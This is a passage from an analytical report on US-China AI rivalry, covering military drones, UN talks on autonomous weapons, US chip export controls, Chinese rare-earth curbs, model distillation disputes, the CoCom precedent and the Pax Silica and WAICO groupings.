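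The war in Ukraine affects the great powers' plans. In a July 2025 memorandum on drones, Hegseth complained that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap ones every year. They make that many in large part because of the war. Chinese officers study the war as well. If American and Chinese purchases of small drones now rise together, the cause may be that both armies are learning from Ukraine. Smith's warning about two countries that respond to a third applies here, as does a result he mentions, that three countries can have an unstable arms race even if every pair would be stable alone.

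### Responding to a rival or to a technology

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what an army would have bought if its rival had not existed. The Pentagon would still want predictive maintenance and office software, but it would have had no reason to start the Replicator drone program. Russia would not have needed a drone that can fly through jamming if Ukraine had not been jamming its drones.

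Timing also helps show whether military AI is an arms race, because in a race each side's steps should follow and respond to the other's. Russian and Ukrainian engineers respond to each other within months, but such exchanges are harder to find between the United States and China. The best example is probably the US Third Offset strategy and the Chinese interest in military AI that followed it, but AlphaGo appeared between the two and may also explain that interest.

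CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* stresses that profit drives most AI innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. This is true of how models are developed, and it explains why so much military AI arrives whether or not the military asked for it. But it explains less about how armies use the models. Once a company has released a capable model, fear of a rival can lead officers to test it for 30 days rather than two years.

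On this evidence, technology explains more of the American and Chinese build-ups than the phrase "arms race" implies, though fear of the other side affects their speed and some individual programmes. In Richardson's model, the drive to arm regardless of the rival's arsenal (g) has risen on both sides, and cheap drones have probably weakened the restraint imposed by cost (a). Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms (k).

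The motive for adopting military AI matters for policy. If the United States and China were arming mainly against each other, restraint by one should slow the other. If both are mostly adopting a new technology, an American pause would have little effect on Chinese purchases, but Flournoy's case for speed also gets weaker, because China would not be racing to exploit every American delay. A rival can't easily see the motive, however. Part of the Pentagon's effort is office software, but Chinese planners who read that it is seeking "Military AI Dominance" have little reason to care about that.

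### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to agree on binding rules by 2026 (Creutz, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). In August 2026 he and the president of the Red Cross warned that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

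The members met in Geneva in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 21 November the conference told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

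*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the treaty's supporters gave way in stages over most of a night before negotiators settled on the word "elaborate". The "protocol" the supporters wanted became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By two in the morning the text contained no binding commitment, but it still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three they had gone, along with "negotiate". Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow.

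Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling while the United States sought a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and had suggested taking five years. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. According to Bot Mutiny, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also leaned towards a non-binding agreement.

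China, by contrast, said it supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. This would be important if China meant the same thing by "autonomous weapon" as other countries do. A 2018 Chinese position paper described the weapons of concern as ones that no human can stop once launched, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so China would lose almost nothing by giving it up. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that in February 2026 China also joined Russia, Israel and the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

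The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) is broader than China's. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Even this would leave out most of Hegseth's seven projects, which do not fire weapons.

None of the three largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, has yet shown that it would give up a weapon it wants. Campaigners now talk of negotiating a treaty among willing states outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but none of the three powers joined either treaty.

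## Export controls, rare earths and the copying of models

The United States and China each try to limit the other's military AI by controlling what the other can buy, though neither has agreed to limit its own by treaty. The United States restricts exports of chips and the machines that make them, while China restricts exports of rare earths, 17 metals that go into the magnets in motors, missiles and chip-making equipment. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of making up for scarce chips by copying American models.

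Outsiders can study economic denial more closely than most parts of a possible AI cold war because rules, licences and sales leave public records. Those records contain many contradictions. For example, the US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies in six months, but Beijing then let few of them in.

### How the American chip controls work

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the best AI chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained the thinking three weeks earlier. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

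To decide which chips need an export licence, BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It calls the result total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The limit in 2022 was 4,800, but a chip above it needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model means linking thousands of chips together.

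Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing power the same, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test. It also began to measure a chip's performance per square millimetre, so that nobody could avoid the limit by joining up many small chips. For a chip as densely packed as the H20, Nvidia's next design for China, the limit on total processing performance (TPP) was now 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368.

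| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Free until April 2025, halted, then allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Normally refused until January 2026, then decided case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | Normally refused |

A seller needs a licence to export a chip above the limit, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, and under "case-by-case review" it considers each on its merits. A president can therefore open or close the Chinese market to a chip by switching between the two policies.

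The *foreign direct product rule* extends American export law to the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It covers products made abroad if they come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory that depends on American equipment, as every leading chip factory does. So if a Chinese company designs its own powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs permission from Washington to deliver it. The United States used the rule this way against one company, Huawei, in 2020, and extended it to advanced AI chips for China in 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule now applies to such chips whatever their destination.

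Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also depended on who owns the buyer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence to buy chips, just as its parent in Shanghai does. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the subsidiary could still rent computing time from a Malaysian company that had bought the chips legally.

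### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to put nearly the whole world under one licensing system. Its "diffusion" rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write another, but no replacement appeared for 18 months.

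*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the resumption to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

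In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided their memory isn't too fast. The bureau evidently chose that limit with particular products in mind, since AMD's MI325X, which the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900.

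Under the rule, American customers' orders come first, and China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as the United States does. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before they go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route. BIS said the relaxation was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Officials had given much the same reason for the ban.

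Few people outside the government knew how many licences BIS was granting until Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the numbers. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips.

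### What may be sold to China in December 2026

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for a summit in China, the administration tightened the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with rented computing, and also formally abolishes the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Together with January's policy, it leaves the law as follows:

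- American companies may apply to sell chips up to about the level of the H200 to buyers in China. BIS decides case by case.
- BIS normally refuses anything better, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also normally refuses to let Chinese-owned companies have even an H200 outside China.
- A foreign data centre needs a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
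- Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need licences because of the risk that someone will send them on to China. American-owned companies are exempt if the shipments are reported.

In practice, far fewer chips reach China than the law allows. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing began to let in some H200s under its own import licences. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

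On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its US-licensed chips to China. It had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the three months to late October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The story also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong is a convenient place to hold the chips because American export law counts it as China, while Beijing's import rules apparently don't count it as the mainland. But the figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and an H200 normally costs well over $20,000. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or it includes many chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold.

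### Have the controls worked?

Nobody has measured precisely how much the controls have reduced China's computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated from a sample of the world's AI supercomputers that the United States had about 75 per cent of the sample's processing power and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered at most a fifth of the total. American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, so they would have had a large lead even without the controls.

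There is better evidence that the chip shortage affects Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but that bans on advanced chips were. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million American chips in six months, presumably because they couldn't get all they wanted at home. A shortage is consistent with the seven-month lag that Epoch AI found in Chinese models, though this doesn't show that chips caused the lag.

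Chinese companies have got around the controls in at least four ways, one of which is stockpiling. Each change to the threshold gave them a warning and some time to buy chips. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule, and DeepSeek used its H800s to build V3 more than a year after BIS had banned their sale.

Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand the previous year, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written evidence, he said that Nvidia has software to help detect smuggling but that no company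 can stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Rented computing was probably the largest gap in the controls, and it was legal for a long time. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that after the administration dropped the diffusion rule without replacing it, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The new threshold of about 760 H200s is strict, since the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 was equivalent to nearly three times that size. But BIS must find out who is really renting. A Chinese company could also spread its work over several data centres, and although the rule adds up centres that share a workload, it can be enforced only if someone notices the sharing.

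China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number BIS later approved for sale from America. Chinese output has grown since then, and Meituan has shown that a company can train a strong model without any American chips. China still can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it slower and more expensive to produce chips as good as TSMC's.

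Huang argues that the United States is best served when the whole world builds its AI on American technology. He reasons that if Chinese programmers write for Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers and the experience that comes with them. This is a reasonable business argument, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in it. But it works only if China's government will let the country keep relying on American chips as long as they are good enough. Beijing has spent heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, long before the controls, and in 2026 it kept H200s out even though its companies were short of computing power. American sales might have slowed Chinese chip-making in 2018, but they seem much less likely to do so now.

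### China's rare-earth controls

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. By May its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago for a week. The licensing rules had an effect much faster than the chip controls did because manufacturers kept small stocks of magnets.

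That autumn each government responded to the other within days. At the end of September BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have caught thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its control list. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, and *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, also notes the resemblance. Chinese officials were to review exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses case by case.

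Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea and both sides retreated. China suspended its October controls for a year, before the most far-reaching part took effect. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American ownership rule until 9 November 2026. On that day the two governments formally extended their truce, and China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The longer suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

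China kept the export licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025. It has only suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radar, optical fibre and ammunition. Beijing imposed the ban in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened controls on chip-making tools and fast memory. The suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

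These controls hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers more than AI laboratories, because AI chips need very little of any rare earth, although the machines that make them use rare-earth magnets. China used the controls mainly to make Washington relax its own, and it worked. The H20 came back on sale during talks about magnets, and the ownership rule lasted about six weeks. Washington has not yet won a concession of similar importance from China with its chip controls.

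This kind of pressure weakens with use. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japanese companies found other suppliers and learned to use less. In July 2025 the Pentagon took a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Replacing Chinese refining will take years, but the United States and China now have a strong reason to depend less on each other. If they succeed, each will have less to lose from a complete break.

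### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls can stop a company from buying computers, but not from sending questions to a model that runs on someone else's. In distillation, the company trains its own model on a very large number of a strong model's answers, without needing that model's weights. It still needs chips and a decent model to start from, but it saves much of the cost of finding out which training methods and examples produce good reasoning.

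On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. In February Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed some 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

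Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. They are right that it is common, and no law specifically forbids it. Developers can legitimately distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to distil their models is breaking its contracts and probably deceiving people. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning for its R1 model, but accepts that the web pages it trained on may include text written by OpenAI's models, a possibility few developers could now rule out for their own training data.

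People disagree more about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts suit the people giving them, since the first makes Chinese success look like theft and the second gives more credit to Chinese engineers.

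If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges had contained 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers teach a model to reason and use tools in a later stage that needs far less text, and a few billion high-quality tokens could make a large difference there.

Distillation would produce a steady lag of a few months, because nobody can copy a model before using it. Ordinary imitation would produce the same lag, since Chinese researchers read American papers and Americans read theirs. Stronger evidence of distillation would be Chinese models lagging most in skills that American companies keep to themselves. The British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 found something like this in cyberattacks. But one model is weak evidence, and Moonshot may have worked less on hacking. If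 the American official is right and American companies manage to block the false accounts, the gap should widen noticeably over the next year.

Export law can do little to stop distillation. The diffusion rule's control on model weights, which BIS has now abolished, would not have stopped anyone from asking a model questions. Chip controls may encourage distillation, since a company that is short of computing power has more to gain from a method that needs less of it.

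### The precedent of CoCom

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran an embargo against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of restricted weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. The embargo also covered China, but the members relaxed it greatly in the 1980s, when China was a useful partner against the Soviet Union. For computers, CoCom used a performance score similar to TPP, and had to keep raising the limit as ordinary machines got faster.

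Companies also got around CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for milling quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from a Norwegian firm. Soviet engineers also copied what they couldn't buy. From the late 1960s they based their main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which gave them a large stock of existing software but left them copying IBM's designs several years late. American officials describe a similar trade-off when they complain about distillation, though the lag is now months rather than years.

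The foreign direct product rule resembles a policy that failed during the First Cold War. In 1982 Ronald Reagan forbade European companies to supply equipment made under American licence for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave in after five months. The current rule has worked better because no advanced chip factory can operate without American tools. The Netherlands and Japan also agreed voluntarily in 2023 to restrict their own chip-making machines. Even so, nobody has built a new CoCom, and an American president can loosen the rules without asking any ally.

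American dependence on its rival is newer. The Soviet Union reduced its sales of manganese and chromium ore to the United States around 1949, as Washington tightened its export controls, but American steelmakers soon found other suppliers. China has a far stronger position in rare earths than the Soviet Union had in those ores, and its companies are far more valuable customers. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products to China in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

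In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguished several aims of an embargo. A government can try to weaken a rival's whole economy (economic warfare), withhold only what would directly help the rival's armed forces (a strategic embargo), or offer or withhold trade to win particular concessions ("tactical linkage"). The chip controls began somewhere between the first two, since AI chips have both civilian and military uses, but exchanging the H20 for magnets was tactical linkage.

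### Would a cold-war power sell its rival chips?

One answer is that no government would do this if it thought it was in a cold war over AI. Washington licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to companies that its own defence department links to the Chinese army, and charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. If American leaders believed that whoever reaches superintelligence first may dominate everyone else, that tariff would be far too little to justify the sales. They have also repeatedly relaxed restrictions as part of trade deals, which is how governments treat a commercial dispute. Trump said in November that some of his officials want "to be friendly with China" and others want "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. He would be unlikely to say that if he saw the rivalry as a struggle for survival.

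The other answer is that the United States sold its enemy sensitive technology during the First Cold War too. In 1972 Richard Nixon's government allowed an American company to sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding tiny, very precise ball bearings, and critics later claimed that these made Soviet missiles more accurate. American companies also helped equip a huge truck factory on the Kama River, and the Soviet army drove its trucks into Afghanistan. In the 1970s Washington asked CoCom for more exceptions than any other member. The sales were part of détente, a policy of managing the conflict more safely, and the two sides still had thousands of nuclear missiles aimed at each other. The United States also keeps its best chips for itself, and Lutnick's wish to get Chinese developers addicted was not friendly.

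The second answer is right that selling chips to China does not rule out a cold war, since by that test the first Cold War would have ended in 1972. But the sales are strong evidence against a cold war over AI leadership itself. Nixon could sell ball-bearing machines without giving up nuclear deterrence, whereas computing power is the main thing a country needs in a race to superintelligence. A government would sell it to a rival only if it thought the race less decisive than Hendrycks and his co-authors believe, or wasn't thinking about the race at all.

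Still, the US government is divided. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its November rule, it took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). At the Senate hearing in December, both Republicans and Democrats treated the chip sales as a danger to the country. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). If Congress takes the decision away from the president, American policy could soon look much more like CoCom.

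Beijing's conduct is more consistent. It has kept out chips that Chinese companies badly want, accepting a real loss to depend less on the United States. This may be partly ordinary protectionism for Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. But Beijing would have less reason to accept that loss if it expected relations to stay bad but get no worse. If it thought war over Taiwan was possible, it would want its own chip industry whatever it believed about superintelligence.

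## Whether the world is dividing into two camps

If the United States and China each end up with their own chips and models, other countries may have to choose whose to use. In 2021 Bryson and Malikova tested an early version of this idea, that only two countries already held AI power. They had repeatedly heard at policy conferences that Europe's only option was to side with America. One witness told a committee of the Council of Europe that a technological "third world war" had begun and that Europe was becoming a colony. An academic made a similar point to 20 Dutch ambassadors with a slide that showed the market values of big companies as bubbles. The slide's title named the United States, the EU and China, but the "China" cluster also included Japanese and South Korean companies.

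### Counting patents and market values

Bryson and Malikova listed every company that had registered at least two AI patents in 2019 with the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for international patents. They used the patent class that best matched AI and credited a subsidiary's patents to its parent, so DeepMind's went to Google's owner, Alphabet. They then added up the companies' stock market values on 10 September 2020 for each of four regions. Europe means the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but not Britain or Switzerland.

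| Region | Market value of the companies | International AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 9.8 trillion, far more than the other three regions together | Far more than the other three regions together |
| China | About 1.5 trillion | About as many as the EEA |
| EEA | €587 billion if the software company SAP counts | About as many as China |
| Rest of the world | Far more than China and the EEA together | Far more than China and the EEA together |

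He and Heeks print the two figures given here in trillions as $9.8 billion and $1.5 billion. They must mean trillions, because Microsoft alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at the time. The figures may also be in euros, the currency Bryson and Malikova used.

Bryson and Malikova concluded that the two-power story exaggerated China's strength in AI and underrated the rest of the world's. Their data support this, but they show the United States far ahead of everyone else. The rest of the world also does not act as a single power. Much of its AI industry is in Japan, South Korea, Britain and other countries friendly to the United States, so anyone who did expect two camps would expect the American one to be much stronger.

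The method has other limits, several of which Bryson and Malikova point out. Some companies, such as Apple, often prefer secrecy to patents. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, so its patents count but it adds nothing to China's market value. SAP narrowly missed the list. A company with two AI patents counts at its full value, whatever it mainly sells. Three of the largest European companies on the list were Swiss, and Switzerland's biggest firms make food and medicines. Several countries known for cyberattacks don't appear at all. Bryson and Malikova say they haven't disproved a new cold war.

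The decision to count only international patents probably matters most. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 per cent of their patents abroad, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, so the count leaves out most Chinese patents. That may be a fair way to remove weak ones, since filing abroad costs money, but it also removes good patents from companies that sell only in China.

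### What newer figures show

Counts that include domestic patents look very different. China received almost 70 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, according to finews.asia's *China Holds Almost All the World's AI Patents*, and most of them apply only in China. Subsidies could have inflated that number. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* describes a test of this, which measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent. Investors valued AI patents more than other patents in both China and the United States, so at least some of the Chinese ones have value.

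*Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, calls the landscape "increasingly bipolar". China leads in the number of patents and the United States in their influence, measured by how often later patents cite them. Europe's share is small. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, looked for breakthrough patents and found the United States ahead overall, China closing the gap and the EU well behind. European innovators also took more than twice as long as Chinese and American ones to replicate a novel patent from abroad. García Herrero's *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* gives the same ranking for AI. Bryson and Malikova's finding that Europe was level with China no longer looks right, partly because the newer studies count differently and partly because China has improved.

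TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, puts the market value of TSMC at about $1.8 trillion and that of the Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix at about $1.5 trillion together. All the technology shares in the main European index are worth about $1.4 trillion in total. Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in October 2025, more than all of these combined.

The number of AI powers depends on what one counts. The United States is far ahead in market value and computing power, it shares the lead in models and patents with China, and neither can make the best chips without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. These measures don't show whether there are two camps, because a camp requires other countries to line up behind a leader. Countries could instead use technology from both powers, just as most airlines are willing to buy from both of the companies that make nearly all large passenger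 jets.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China now each lead a group of countries. The American group, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that the State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India followed early in 2026. Ten more joined at a second summit that June, bringing the total to 24. They were the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries including Argentina and Panama, and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

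The most concrete project so far is a system for certifying where chips and minerals come from, so that they clear customs faster. CoCom, by contrast, ran an embargo. The certification system begins with a trial in Panama's ports. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Even the maximum total, $150 million, would buy only a few thousand of Nvidia's best chips. In a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts wondered what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

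China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the founders, as well as Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (CCTV News, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

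WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, but none of its main functions would stop a member from buying American chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

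So far WAICO has mostly recruited members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, with help for poorer countries as its focus (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Some experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that it had few African members, which is hard to reconcile with the ten that Stan lists.

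WAICO could matter most through the standards it sets. If its members agreed on rules for how AI agents identify themselves or make payments, and Chinese products met those rules while American ones didn't, buyers would drift towards China without any government ordering them to. The experts thought the two countries might well split over standards for agents, though they haven't yet.

Neither group requires its members to stay out of the other. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. During the Cold War, by contrast, no country belonged to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. More than half of the UN's 193 members have joined neither group, even counting every EU country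 as a member of Pax Silica.

### Who lined up at the summits of 2026

Governments also met repeatedly in 2026 to discuss AI, and how they divided depended on the subject. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States and China then both endorsed the summit's mild declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. A year earlier in Paris, China had signed a similar text, but the United States and Britain had refused.

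The United States and China both refused to sign the declaration on military AI at that month's summit in Spain, so countries worried about autonomous weapons could not have solved their problem by siding with either one.

When the G7, the club of rich democracies, met in France in June, its leaders held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. The guest countries included India, South Korea and Brazil, and Brazil signed up to WAICO a month later. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 UN members. A White House adviser represented the United States and talked about adoption and economic growth. In written submissions beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. China has designed its offer around this demand for help. Xinhua quotes Xi Jinping describing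 WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese proposal. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not be allowed to govern AI, a statement that could apply to China as easily as to America. No Western government signed. This is the clearest evidence of a divide in the round of summits, but WAICO does very little at present.

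Business leaders have also cooperated across the two camps. A new UN-backed commission on AI includes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the leaders of Rwanda, Singapore and, again, Kazakhstan.

### Europe, India and the Gulf

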